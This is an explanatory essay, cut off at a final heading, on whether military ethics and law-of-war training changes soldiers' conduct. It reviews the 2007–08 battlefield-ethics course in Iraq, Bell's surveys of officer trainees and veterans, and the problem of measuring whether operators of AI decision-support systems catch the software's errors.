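# Does Ethics Training Change What Soldiers and AI Operators Do Under Pressure?

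## What would count as training that changes conduct?

Military ethics training teaches members of an armed force the law, rules and values that should guide their behaviour, above all towards people who are not fighting. Every state has accepted a duty to provide some of it, because the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige governments to spread knowledge of them "in time of peace as in time of war" and to include them in military instruction (Jasutis and Mikova, *Parameters of Effective Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, 2023). The Conventions are the core of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. IHL requires a force to attack only military targets, to avoid attacks expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain, and to care for the wounded of both sides. It protects non-combatants, people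 who take no part in the fighting or no longer do, such as villagers, prisoners and enemies too badly hurt to fight on.

A military force also has its own rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how its members may use force in a particular operation. These can be stricter than the law. The law professor Chris Jenks points out in *The Efficacy of the U.S. Army’s Law of War Training Program* (Articles of War, 2020) that they are the commander's rules, but US staffs put them in the legal annex to an operations order, which encourages soldiers to mistake them for law.

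### What soldiers learn, and when

Much of the teaching takes the form of a briefing. In the US Army, as Jenks described the system in 2020, recruits learned the Soldier's Rules: fight only enemy combatants, do not harm those who surrender, destroy no more than the mission requires, treat civilians humanely, do not steal, and report violations. A military lawyer or certified paralegal reviewed the rules with each unit every year, and sometimes again before deployment. Officers and sergeants had further lessons on planning operations lawfully. In 2025 the Army cut its mandatory training items from 27 to 16 and let commanders decide whether to drop training in several areas, including the law of war, according to Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025). The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness*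 gives the totals as 24 and 17. Other countries vary widely in how much time they spend on the subject. In a 2009 tally that Jasutis and Mikova reprint, Finland reported between one and 12 hours a year and Germany 16 to 20.

Values lessons, by contrast, try to turn a list of qualities into habit. Each service publishes the qualities it expects of its members; the Royal Navy's are commitment, courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity and loyalty. Instructors and commanders instil them by example and by promoting people who live up to them. The military ethicist David Whetham remarks in *Military Ethics Education* (2023) that Aristotle would have found this method familiar. Whetham's centre at King's College London also produces material for case discussions, including a deck of playing cards with 52 questions, one of which is whether a soldier should challenge an apparently illegal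 order, and how. A sergeant can use the cards on a firing range or between tasks.

In field exercises, soldiers practise handling the same problems. Belgian units preparing for an operation take a refresher on the law and their rules of engagement, and practise applying both on the ground. Officers may spend far longer on the subject. The US Military Academy at West Point takes four years, whereas the Army's Officer Candidate School takes three months. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, classes West Point's IHL training as high-intensity and the shorter school's as low-intensity, although both teach the same norms.

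Most ethics training happens before deployment, but NATO's standard calls for instruction both before and during an operation. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated a programme that an American division ran in Iraq about halfway through a fifteen-month tour.

Whetham distinguishes training, which teaches what to do in a specific situation, from education, which equips a person to make sense of situations that nobody has rehearsed. Soldiers can be trained not to shoot a man who has his hands up, but deciding whether a man on a roof with a telephone is directing mortar fire or calling his sister takes judgment. Jenks notes that the Soldier's Rules have clear right answers, while much of the law of war depends on whether a decision was reasonable under stress and with incomplete information. In ordinary usage,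 "ethics training" covers a good deal of both training and education, and "education" tends to mean the longer programmes that aim at judgment and character. The distinction matters for judging results because an examiner can check a drilled response by staging the drilled situation, but needs a case the course never covered to check education.

### A ladder of outcomes

Attendance is the easiest thing to count. When the US Department of Defense reissued its law-of-war directive in 2020, it added a requirement that programmes to prevent violations be "effective", but did not define the word. Jenks argued that the Army could report how many soldiers had attended each level of instruction, but not whether the instruction had prevented any violations.

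An ethics course might change several things between attendance and the prevention of a violation. These can be ranked by how close each one comes to conduct.

| Outcome | What it means | How an evaluator measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The soldier can state the rule | A test before and after the course |
| Attitudes | The soldier thinks the rule is right, even at some cost | Agreement with statements, for example about accepting risk to spare civilians |
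| Stated intentions | The soldier expects to act on the rule | Questions such as "Would you report a comrade who...?" |
| Self-reported conduct | The soldier gives an account of his or her own actions | Surveys during or after deployment |
| Observed or recorded conduct | Somebody else saw the act, or a record of it exists | Observers, video, complaints, investigations |

People can skip rungs of the ladder. A soldier who thinks the rules are nonsense, for example, may still follow them for fear of a court martial. Success on one rung also does not guarantee success on the next, as the invented case of an infantryman, Private Tolland, can show.

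After an hour's briefing at his home base, Tolland answers every question correctly, including one on whether troops may wreck a family's belongings during a search. He also suspects that the people who wrote the rule have never searched a house. He has learned the law, but his opinion of it hasn't changed. A month later his platoon sergeant, whom he admires, spends an evening discussing a case from an earlier tour, when a squad wrecked a shop and the unit lost its best informant. Tolland changes his mind about the rule. On a questionnaire that week he sincerely agrees that he would report a comrade who mistreated a civilian.

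In the third month of the deployment, Tolland's friend loses a leg to a bomb. The next day the platoon searches a house nearby. One of the squad hits the owner, who has done nothing, and Tolland smashes a cupboard and throws the family's food into the yard. He does not report the blow, though he had sincerely intended to report such things. He had not foreseen that doing so could mean turning in a man as upset as he was.

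Some weeks later the platoon fills in an anonymous survey. One item, taken from the US Army's real questionnaires in Iraq, asks about damaging or destroying private property "when it was not necessary". Tolland ticks "never". He now remembers the damage as necessary because there might have been a weapon in the cupboard, so he isn't exactly lying. The owner has filed a claim for compensation, with photographs. An evaluator would count Tolland as a success unless they also saw the claims file.

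Most of the published evidence concerns attitudes and reasoning rather than behaviour. *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* (Messervey, Peach and colleagues, 2023) says that military ethics training has tended to use classroom instruction to impart attitudes and improve deliberate reasoning. It reports that only one study had looked at the effect on the behaviour of deployed personnel. Bell finds little systematic quantitative research on whether IHL training changes battlefield behaviour, and he distinguishes his surveys of officer trainees' views from his surveys of what combat veterans remember. Whetham says of whether ethics teaching works, "In short – yes", but his figures for the playing cards, such as 881 of 945 Colombian army respondents who found them useful, measure users' opinions of the product, not changes in their attitudes or behaviour. He concedes that effects on behaviour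 are much harder to demonstrate than effects on attitudes, especially during a combat deployment.

### Why conduct in war is hard to measure

Misconduct in war often has few witnesses, and they have reasons to keep quiet. The perpetrator risks prison, a comrade who speaks up risks losing the goodwill of people his life may depend on, and civilians may not know where to complain or may not dare. Official records therefore include only what somebody chose to report. Training that makes soldiers more willing to report can raise the recorded number of violations while the actual number falls. Jasutis and Mikova, drawing on a UN guide, suggest tracking reports of violations as one sign of changed behaviour, but a rise in reports alone doesn't show whether abuse has increased or people have become more willing to report it.

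Anonymous surveys remove some of the fear, and soldiers do admit on them to hitting and cursing civilians. But evaluators can't match an anonymous survey to the same soldier's answers before the training, or check it against a record, so they have to compare groups. The wording of the questions also affects the answers, as Tolland's cupboard shows. And whatever else soldiers learn from an ethics course, they learn which answers the institution would like.

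Trained soldiers also need to be compared with untrained soldiers in similar conditions. Units go where the operation needs them, so one battalion may spend its tour in a quiet district while another loses someone every week. If the first behaves better, its training may not be the reason. The evaluation of a programme in Mali, which Jasutis and Mikova present as a case study, went further than most but lacked such a comparison. Beyond Peace, the organisation that evaluated it, gave the soldiers questionnaires in weeks one and ten and found that their knowledge of IHL and human rights had improved. The trainer also gathered feedback from partners and observers, who reported no major violations after the training, whereas such reports had been frequent before it. These results are encouraging, but the account includes no comparable battalion that went without the course, so a calmer sector,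 a new commander or less reporting could explain the drop in reported violations just as well.

A controlled comparison would randomly assign the new training among similar units bound for the same theatre. It would have to assign whole companies rather than individual soldiers, because soldiers talk to one another and some courses work through the unit's own leaders. Since governments must teach the law of war, the remaining companies would get the usual briefing or take the new course some months later. Evaluators would survey everyone before the course and at fixed points afterwards. They would also record each company's combat exposure (the number of dangerous or violent events its members had been through), because heavy fighting is associated with misconduct.

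At least one measure would have to come from outside the unit, such as civilian complaints, compensation claims, patrol video or medical examinations of detainees, and the people assessing this material should not know which companies took the course. The comparison would also need many companies, because grave violations are rare and, with only a few companies on each side, a single bad squad could decide the result.

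Existing research falls well short of that design. In *Military Ethics Education For Technology-Immersed Battlefields*, Pluis, Oomen and colleagues (2026) write that the effectiveness of ethics education in the Dutch armed forces remains unclear. They studied participants' experiences of one course for ethics trainers and recommend that future studies use larger samples and take measurements before and after training. Both changes would help, but without a comparison group, evaluators still could not tell whether the training caused any change, the same problem they had in Mali.

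### Moral injury and AI operators

Ethics training may also matter to the soldiers themselves. A potentially morally injurious event is one in which a person does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates their deep moral beliefs, or is betrayed in a way that violates them. Moral injury is the lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of meaning that can follow. The American clinician Jonathan Shay, whose definition Whetham quotes, tied the term to betrayal by someone in legitimate authority when the stakes are high. Pluis and colleagues also include regret over one's own choices. Tolland might develop moral injury years later, if he stops believing there was a weapon in the cupboard.

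An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data, such as drone video or intercepted calls, and recommends targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects. An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or can override such a system. Armed forces that adopt this software commonly promise to keep it under human oversight, and they have to keep working out what that means. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said the command is constantly refining its oversight of AI.

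The promise protects civilians only if the person notices when the software is wrong, and policy relies on training to make sure they do. NATO's standard already lists personnel involved in targeting among those who may need specialised instruction in the law of war, and Jasutis and Mikova would add AI to the general syllabus. Whether the instruction works is the same question as for Tolland. An operator can pass a test on the system's error rates, believe firmly that a human should check every recommendation, and say that she would reject a doubtful one. She may still approve one at the end of a long shift, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants.

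An AI operator's conduct is in one respect easier to study than a soldier's, because the software can log each recommendation, the operator's decision and how long it took. But a log of approvals shows only that the operator agreed with the machine. To learn whether the operator catches its mistakes, someone has to establish independently which recommendations were wrong. After a strike, that can mean finding out who was in a destroyed building.

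## Did the battlefield ethics programme in Iraq reduce misconduct?

The programme that Warner and colleagues evaluated grew out of a survey. In 2006 the coalition commander in Iraq, General George Casey, asked for an assessment of his troops' ethics. The Army already sent a Mental Health Advisory Team to Iraq every year to ask soldiers about stress and morale, and the team added questions about their treatment of non-combatants. *Engaged Leadership* (Warner, 2011) calls this the first systematic assessment of battlefield ethics in a combat zone since the Second World War. The team chose the units that had seen the most combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*), so the results probably overstate misconduct across the whole force.

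Of 1,320 soldiers, 37% said they had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13% had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6% had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. 36% agreed that they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44% agreed that they would do so for injuring or killing an innocent person. Jelinek gave a higher figure for reporting a killing or wounding, a little over half, but the Army's later report gives 45.5% after adjusting for sex, rank and time in Iraq, so it is safer to say fewer than half. According to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

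General David Petraeus, who had succeeded Casey, responded with a letter urging the troops to keep to their values. The next survey, in autumn 2007, had similar results. Among 2,195 soldiers, 34% had insulted non-combatants, 14% had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. The share willing to report a killing had fallen to 41%. According to the U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), 81% said they had already received training in the proper treatment of non-combatants. The misconduct rates in both years are therefore mostly those of trained soldiers, and lack of training can't fully explain them.

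The same report warns that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that local medical staff and leaders chose who filled in the survey in most units. In small-group interviews, one soldier said of ethics classes, "A 30 minute class won't change my opinion." Others wanted to hear from people who had already faced such situations.

### A lesson from one's own sergeant

Major General Rick Lynch, who commanded the division responsible for central Iraq, ordered a new course for all his soldiers. The division psychiatrist led the team that wrote it, which also included a lawyer, a surgeon, a personnel officer and a chaplain. The team found plenty of published material on prisoners, medical ethics and rare dilemmas, such as whether to shoot a child who might betray a hidden patrol, but little on soldiers' everyday encounters with civilians.

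The course took 60 to 90 minutes and relied on clips from feature films. A leader began with the Army's values, the law of war, the Soldier's Rules and the survey results on misconduct. He then played a scene from *Platoon* in which a unit searches a village just after a fight, a situation much like the one in which Private Tolland smashed the cupboard. He was supposed to stop there, ask about coping with stress and how much force was prudent, and name the warning signs: cursing, destroying property for no reason and killing animals. A clip from *The Patriot*, in which a civilian treats the wounded of both sides, introduced a discussion of looting and the care of injured enemies. Other clips showed a child who might be a combatant (*Black Hawk Down*), soldiers unsure whether to fire (*Three Kings*) and a civilian killed in confused street fighting (*Home of the Brave*). The discussion after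 the last clip was about reporting. Leaders were to explain that investigators look into combat incidents to find wrongdoing, but also to reassure soldiers who acted properly and to learn from what happened.

The division used "chain teaching", in which senior commanders taught the leaders directly below them, who then taught their own subordinates, until every squad had met in a small group with its immediate superior. All leaders used the same disc and script, but they were encouraged to discuss whatever their unit was dealing with that week. Warner's essay credits this arrangement, more than the film clips, with the results, because soldiers heard what was expected of them from the person who gave them orders instead of from a visiting chaplain or lawyer. The evaluation can't confirm that, since no group watched the clips without its leaders or had the discussion without the clips.

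The division taught the course between 11 December 2007 and 30 January 2008, seven to eight months into a fifteen-month tour.

### What soldiers reported before and after

Warner and colleagues studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Their "before" group was the 397 members of the brigade who had completed the Army's 2007 survey three to four months into the tour. For the "after" group, they randomly selected 25 soldiers from each of 20 companies, and 421 of the 500 agreed to take part. These soldiers left unsigned questionnaires in sealed envelopes in a locked box at the aid station. This second survey took place three to four months after the course, so roughly ten to twelve months into the tour.

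The table compares the brigade's answers with those from the surveys across Iraq. The p-value is the probability of a change between the two brigade samples at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as a clear result.

| Soldiers who reported... | Iraq, 2006 | Iraq, 2007 | Brigade before | Brigade after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
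| Insulting or cursing non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% | 0.004 |
| Damaging property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% | below 0.0001 |
| Hitting or kicking a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 0.093 |
| Seeing a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | – | – | 8.6% | 2.9% | 0.0007 |
| Unit members "modifying" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% | 6.6% | 4.5% | 0.261 |
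| Unit members "ignoring" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.724 |
| Being willing to report mistreatment | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% | below 0.0001 |
| Being willing to report an injury or killing | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% | below 0.0001 |

Property damage fell most clearly. Before the course, 54 of 397 soldiers admitted to it, and afterwards 21 of 421 did. Warner and colleagues describe this as a 63% drop, which is 8.6 percentage points, or about one soldier in twelve. Across the whole brigade, that would be about 300 people. Given the sample sizes, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from one soldier in 22 to one in eight.

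The number of soldiers who admitted hitting or kicking also fell, from 24 (6.1%) to 14 (3.3%), but chance could produce a difference that small. The figures are consistent with anything from no change to a fall of five or six percentage points, which would nearly have ended the practice. A study would need about 900 soldiers in each sample to have a good chance of confirming the observed drop. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most serious act that soldiers were asked to admit. The researchers did not ask soldiers whether they themselves had stolen from civilians or unlawfully killed anyone, keeping to milder and somewhat subjective acts in the hope of honest answers. Reports of bending or ignoring the rules of engagement hardly changed, though they were uncommon to begin with.

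Attitudes changed more than conduct. The proportion of soldiers who agreed that torture should be allowed to save a soldier's life fell from 38.8% to 27.3%. The proportion who had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond fell from 30.0% to 11.2%. Willingness to report misconduct rose by more than 20 percentage points on every question about it, but after the course over a third of soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

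Soldiers' willingness to report an offence depended surprisingly little on how serious it was. After the course, 64.4% said they would report an injury or killing, and 60.8% said they would report a failure to follow general orders. These answers seem to reflect a general attitude to reporting more than a judgement about each case. Nobody measured whether the brigade's soldiers actually made more reports. The only evidence of what they did comes from a question about whether they had stopped a comrade from mistreating someone. Before the course, 34 soldiers said they had seen mistreatment and 20 said they had stopped it. Afterwards, 12 said they had seen it and 12 said they had stopped it. If the same 12 soldiers gave both answers, soldiers had become more willing to step in, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

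### Which soldiers mistreated civilians

Warner and colleagues also examined how offenders differed from other soldiers. In the post-training sample, 28 soldiers had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked a non-combatant. The researchers gave every soldier a combat exposure score from 0 to 45, based on 15 kinds of event such as being ambushed, seeing dead Americans or searching houses. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant.

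Each additional point of exposure multiplied the odds of mistreatment by 1.07, so ten more points would nearly double them (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). For a soldier whose chance of mistreating someone was 5%, that would raise it to about 9%. Differences of ten points were common in the brigade. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19.1 points, and the others 8.2.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was not associated with mistreatment once the researchers accounted for combat exposure and other factors. Before that adjustment, the odds of committing mistreatment were 4.2 times as high among soldiers who screened positive for PTSD as among the rest. Afterwards, the odds ratio was 1.00. On this analysis, soldiers with PTSD had behaved worse because they had been through more fighting. PTSD is a popular explanation for atrocities, and some press accounts of murder cases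 from Iraq had relied on it.

That finding is uncertain because only eight of the 28 offenders screened positive for PTSD, and a model with nine factors and 28 cases gives unstable estimates. Soldiers with depression had 2.9 times the odds of misconduct after adjustment, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Still, later work agrees about PTSD. *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) found only a slight association between PTSD and misconduct (a coefficient of 0.04). The association was far stronger for aggression (0.30), and also stronger for witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13).

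Using the 2007 survey across Iraq, the U.S. Army Medical Command identified nine experiences, any one of which could statistically account for the link between longer time in Iraq and cursing at civilians. They include ambushes, nearby bombs, handling human remains, and being under threat but unable to respond because of the rules of engagement. The number of earlier tours made no difference.

Warner and colleagues conclude that units likely to see the heaviest fighting should get priority for ethics training. This is a sensible way to reach the soldiers at greatest risk, but the researchers did not test whether the course improved those soldiers' conduct as much as anyone else's. They compared soldiers with high and low combat exposure only on their opinions of the course, which were similar.

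### Whether the course caused the improvement

Every brigade in the division took the course within the same seven weeks, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and anything else that changed between autumn 2007 and spring 2008 could have contributed to the results. Warner and colleagues say that a randomised design was impossible in an operational environment.

The two anonymous samples also contained different people. They looked broadly alike, though the second was a little older and more senior, with 52% junior enlisted soldiers compared with 58% in the first. Chance could easily explain that difference, which would make the course look only slightly better than it was. In a comment published alongside the study and reported by MDedge, Jennifer Leaning and Michael Lappi of Harvard praised the design but noted that soldiers came and went during the deployment, which complicates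 the sampling. Before the course, the brigade's rates were close to those for the Army in Iraq as a whole, so it was not an unusually bad group that would have tended to improve anyway.

Self-report is a bigger problem. Soldiers in the second sample had heard their own leaders explain what they expected, using a script that included the earlier survey's results on misconduct and unwillingness to report it. A few months later, they answered the questions from that survey. Warner and colleagues reply that both surveys were equally anonymous and that the second came months after the course, so a wish to give approved answers is unlikely to explain the difference. But soldiers answering anonymously could still remember which answers their leaders wanted.

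Some soldiers seem to have agreed with statements out of habit. More than half agreed with each of nine statements about the course, including the criticism that it gave the impression that all soldiers were committing violations. But habit can't explain all the results, because agreement with the statements in favour of torture went down.

The word "necessary" could instead have raised reported misconduct after the course. A soldier who has just learned that wrecking furniture is a warning sign may start to count acts he once considered part of the job, in which case the survey would understate any improvement. The best sign of a real change is the fall in reports of comrades' brutality, from 8.6% to 2.9%, because soldiers answering that question were not accusing themselves. Loyalty may have influenced those answers too.

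The months after the course may also have been quieter. The combat questions covered the whole deployment, so soldiers ten to twelve months in should have had far more to report than soldiers three or four months in. Yet 50% of those surveyed before the course had come under attack or ambush, compared with 51% of those surveyed afterwards. The figures were 37% and 39% for small-arms fire, and 28% and 27% for searching homes or buildings. The share who had been under threat and unable to respond fell from 30% to 23%, which is impossible if the same people were answering about a longer period. A few experiences did become more common, such as seeing dead Americans (29% to 37%). Warner and colleagues treat the higher figures as the expected result of more time in Iraq, but most of the increases are surprisingly small. If fighting had died down, soldiers would have had less provocation and perhaps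 fewer houses to search.

The percentages don't prove that combat eased between the surveys, because they count soldiers who had an experience at least once. A man ambushed in June and eight more times by March counts the same in both surveys. But other evidence also suggests that combat eased. Soldiers in the Army's discussion groups in October and November 2007 agreed unanimously that the surge, that year's reinforcement of American troops, was making Iraq more secure. By early 2009 combat exposure was lower than in any earlier survey except the one in 2004.

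Warner and colleagues' main defence is that conduct usually worsened during a tour. They cite an analysis of everyone in the 2007 survey, provided by Colonel Paul Bliese of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, in which more time in Iraq was associated with more misconduct and less willingness to report it. They argue that if the brigade improved against that trend, the course is the likely reason.

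The Army's published analysis of the same survey complicates this defence. Reported misconduct rose for about nine months and then declined, and combat exposure could not explain the decline. The brigade's second survey took place after that turning point. Part of the earlier rise may also reflect how misconduct was measured. Warner and colleagues say that the 2007 questions covered conduct since the start of the deployment, so a soldier in his ninth month was answering for nine months and a newcomer for one. Higher reported misconduct in the ninth month therefore doesn't show that soldiers behaved worse then than in the first. The defence is stronger for willingness to report, which doesn't accumulate over a deployment.

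The sources also disagree on when the first survey took place. Warner and colleagues place it in August 2007, but the Army's report gives 2 September to 23 October. If the brigade arrived in May, as the timing of the course implies, the "before" answers could cover as much as five and a half months, against three for the "after" answers. A period less than twice as long would not by itself produce a fall of nearly two-thirds in property damage, though it could account for some of it. It could more easily explain the smaller fall in cursing. A count of the brigade's compensation claims might have shown how much of the change was real, but the researchers used no records from outside the survey.

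### What happened to the programme afterwards

No one seems to have repeated the evaluation. Warner and colleagues knew of no other systematic assessment in 2011, and Messervey and colleagues still counted only one in 2023. The Army could have followed up when its advisory team returned to Iraq in early 2009. That time, the team surveyed whole platoons chosen at random, which improved the sampling but made it easier to trace answers to a small group. Review boards worried that soldiers might incriminate themselves, and the team removed the questions on possible war crimes, according to the U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) VI* (2009). Those questions were the only measure that could have shown whether misconduct was falling elsewhere.

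The 2008 Army report recommended that the service "revise and validate" its ethics training, and Congress asked the Department of Defense to cover ways of improving it in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). In 2009, NATO set up a group to develop training in moral dilemmas for its members' forces. Warner and colleagues offered their results as a guide for such work.

The evidence does not show whether the course would work for recruits or for units about to deploy. The soldiers in the study had spent seven or eight months in Iraq, and most had already received conventional training. Together with others who had been there, they could compare the film of a village search with searches they had carried out, and they then returned to the same streets. The researchers did not test the ninety-minute course on soldiers who had not yet met an Iraqi civilian, and they took no measurements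 more than four months afterwards.

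## Does ethics education before deployment shape officers and their units?

The soldiers who took the ninety-minute course in Iraq already knew the kind of streets and searches it covered. Officers get most of their ethics education before they have commanded anyone. The political scientist Andrew Bell compared three routes to becoming a U.S. Army officer to find out whether that education makes officers more willing to spare civilians.

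Bell studied West Point, the three-month Officer Candidate School and the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students part-time at civilian universities. All three teach the same norms, drawn from IHL, the Army's ethic and values, and US military law, but with different intensity. He surveyed 1,126 trainees, each at either the beginning or the end of a programme. He also surveyed civilian students at the start and end of university, to check whether young people's views on killing change between 18 and 22 even without military training.

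### Choosing between soldiers and civilians

Almost any trainee will agree that soldiers should protect civilians, so Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, asked what they would give up to do it. Bell calls the problem the "combatant's trilemma" because protecting civilians competes with gaining a military advantage and with force protection, the safety of one's own troops.

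Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* gives the example of an enemy outpost next to a family's house. A commander can call in an airstrike, which destroys the outpost at no risk to the unit but may kill the family. Sending in troops to fight at close quarters takes the outpost and spares the family, but risks the soldiers' lives. Doing nothing keeps both the soldiers and the family safe, but leaves the enemy in place.

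In his surveys, Bell asked trainees whether they agreed with statements about these choices. One statement was that intentionally killing a civilian is justifiable when the mission requires it, and another was that it is justifiable if it would save a soldier's life. A third was about whether the trainee would put members of the unit at risk to limit accidental civilian deaths.

These statements test different things. Intentionally killing a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting is a war crime, even if it helps the mission or saves soldiers' lives. A trainee who agrees with either of the first two statements has rejected a basic rule of the course, unless he or she is picturing a civilian who has picked up a rifle, which the wording allows. The law lets soldiers attack such a civilian. The third statement has no clear legal answer, because lawyers disagree about how much extra risk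 troops must accept to spare civilians.

### Which answers moved

First-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC held similar views. They tended to reject killing a civilian for the mission but accept it to save a soldier. The table compares them with cadets in their final year.

| Statement | West Point | ROTC | Civilian students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a civilian is justifiable to accomplish the mission | Clear shift towards disagreement | Smaller but significant shift towards disagreement | No significant change |
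| Killing a civilian is justifiable to save a soldier | From weak agreement to disagreement | Weak agreement throughout | Weak agreement throughout |
| I would risk my unit's safety to limit civilian deaths | Significant shift towards agreement | No significant change | No significant change |

Light training therefore had some effect. ROTC cadets became more protective of civilians when this made the mission less successful, and Bell reports the same pattern for low-intensity training generally, which includes Officer Candidate School. That training changed little or nothing when protecting civilians put their own soldiers at risk. ROTC students about to become officers still leaned, on average, towards the view that killing a civilian is justified if it saves a soldier, while final-year West Point cadets put civilians ahead of their own troops' safety.

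The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL worldwide, based a report on Bell's surveys. Its summary highlights force protection and military advantage as competing pressures. The ICRC has a stake in whether such training works, since it trains soldiers and fighters in IHL itself. Still, a finding that part-time training leaves officers willing to trade a civilian's life for a soldier's does not make the training look effective.

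### Did West Point cause the shift?

Cadets choose their programme, so those at West Point may differ from those who join ROTC at a state university. But first-years in the two groups gave statistically indistinguishable answers and had similar demographic profiles, so West Point did not simply admit people who already cared more about civilians. This comparison can't rule out that West Point admitted people who were readier to absorb whatever the Army taught them.

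Bell also surveyed different cadets in the first and final years, and some cadets leave before graduating. Suppose that 100 cadets enter, that 40 of them would accept risk to spare civilians, and that 20 leave before graduation. If all 20 came from the other 60, then 40 of the remaining 80 would accept the risk, and the share would have risen from 40% to 50% without anybody changing their mind. This example is extreme, and dropouts could explain the gap between the programmes only if West Point disproportionately lost cadets unwilling to accept the risk, and did so much more than ROTC. A study that surveyed the same cadets at entry and graduation would show whether they changed their minds.

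Political leanings are one trait that could distort such comparisons. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions and found that those who leaned Democratic generally gave civilian protection more weight than those who leaned Republican, and that training did not fully close the gap. A year group's answers may therefore depend partly on who enrolled that year.

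If West Point did cause the shift, it is unclear which part of it was responsible. Its cadets' extra law classes did not appear to explain the difference from ROTC. Graduates whom Bell interviewed stressed ethics simulations, discussions of problems that leaders had faced, and time with combat veterans. In his journal article, Bell credits "socialization", the process by which a group's members take on its norms. He found that shifting cadets from protecting their own troops to protecting civilians may require an intensive form of it. Ratner counts the Army's system of career rewards and punishments as part of that process, because cadets may not take lessons in restraint seriously if the officers teaching them were promoted without practising it.

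This weakens Bell's recommendation that humanitarian organisations and armed forces increase the intensity, duration and scope of IHL training. Bell uses "IHL training" to mean all the instruction in law, ethics and military justice that trainees receive, and West Point cadets receive it while living in a military institution for four years. An army that added 50 hours of law lectures to a three-month course would not be copying West Point. Most armies could not afford to copy it either, since West Point costs nearly three times as much per graduate as ROTC.

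Like the soldiers in Iraq, final-year cadets may also have learned the official answers, and even a sincere answer is about an imaginary battle. On the ladder of outcomes, Bell's trainee survey measures attitudes, and the statement about risking one's unit measures stated intentions.

### What veterans remember about their officers

Bell tried to get closer to measuring conduct by surveying Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. He asked how much their unit's leader had emphasised enforcing the rules of IHL, protecting civilians, ethical values, and general rules unrelated to IHL. He then compared leaders who graduated from West Point with those from ROTC and Officer Candidate School.

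In the veterans' accounts, West Point graduates enforced IHL rules more often, a statistically significant difference. They also scored higher on ethical values and on protecting civilians, but these differences were not significant, which Bell attributes to the sample size. His summary does not give the number of veterans. He found no significant difference on general rules.

The result for general rules supports Bell's argument. Veterans often know where their lieutenant trained, and someone impressed by West Point might rate its graduates higher on everything. That bias should also have raised their ratings for ordinary discipline. But the sample was too small to confirm two expected differences, so it was also too small to show that the groups were equal on general rules. With four independent comparisons, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck is about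 19% (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). It would be somewhat lower here because the same veterans gave all four ratings.

For the last step, Bell asked veterans to rate on a seven-point scale whether the leader had told the unit that protecting civilians mattered because of "who we are as American soldiers" or because it was right, and whether the unit had "prioritized the protection of civilians". The two answers were very strongly correlated. Related questions on leadership and conduct gave similar results.

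Bell controlled for several things that might have produced the link:

- **Unit discipline and morale.** Soldiers in a well-run, cheerful unit may speak well of everything about it.
- **Enemy threat and time under fire.** Leaders may find it easier to talk about restraint, and units to practise it, where there is less shooting.
- **Population density.** Units in crowded towns meet more civilians than units in empty country do.
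- **Deployment year.** The United States changed its counterinsurgency policy in 2006, and orders from above could have altered both what leaders said and what their units did.

The link survived all of these controls. But the same veteran supplied both answers, often years after the events, and both were about protecting civilians. Pride or shame about his tour may affect how he remembers both his lieutenant's principles and his platoon's conduct. Controlling for morale removes only part of this problem, because the veteran rated morale too. The platoon may also influence the lieutenant, who may find it more natural to tell his soldiers that treating people well is who they are if they already do so.

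Paid surveys of people with unusual credentials can also attract impostors. Bell and Gift (2023), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, hired a well-known market research firm and found that over 81% of respondents seemed to have misrepresented their credentials to take the survey and get paid. Impostors who tick "agree" for every question would make leaders' words and units' conduct look closely linked. Bell does not explain in his summary of the veteran survey how he recruited respondents, so there is no reason to assume that it had this problem, but readers would want to know how he checked that they had served.

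Bell's evidence also doesn't fully connect education before deployment to the protection of civilians. That argument has two steps: West Point graduates emphasise ethics more, and units whose leaders emphasise ethics behave better. His evidence for the second step concerns leaders who appealed to values, but his results on values were among those that missed statistical significance when he compared West Point graduates with other officers. His summary doesn't directly compare how units under the two kinds of officer treated civilians.

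The veteran survey therefore ranks a little above the trainee survey as evidence, somewhere between self-reported and observed conduct. But veterans describe their own units, and a unit's priorities are harder to pin down than whether anyone hit a prisoner. The Army knows where each officer trained, so researchers could use incident reports and compensation claims that identify the unit to compare platoons led by West Point graduates with other platoons in the same district.

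### Sergeants and other armies

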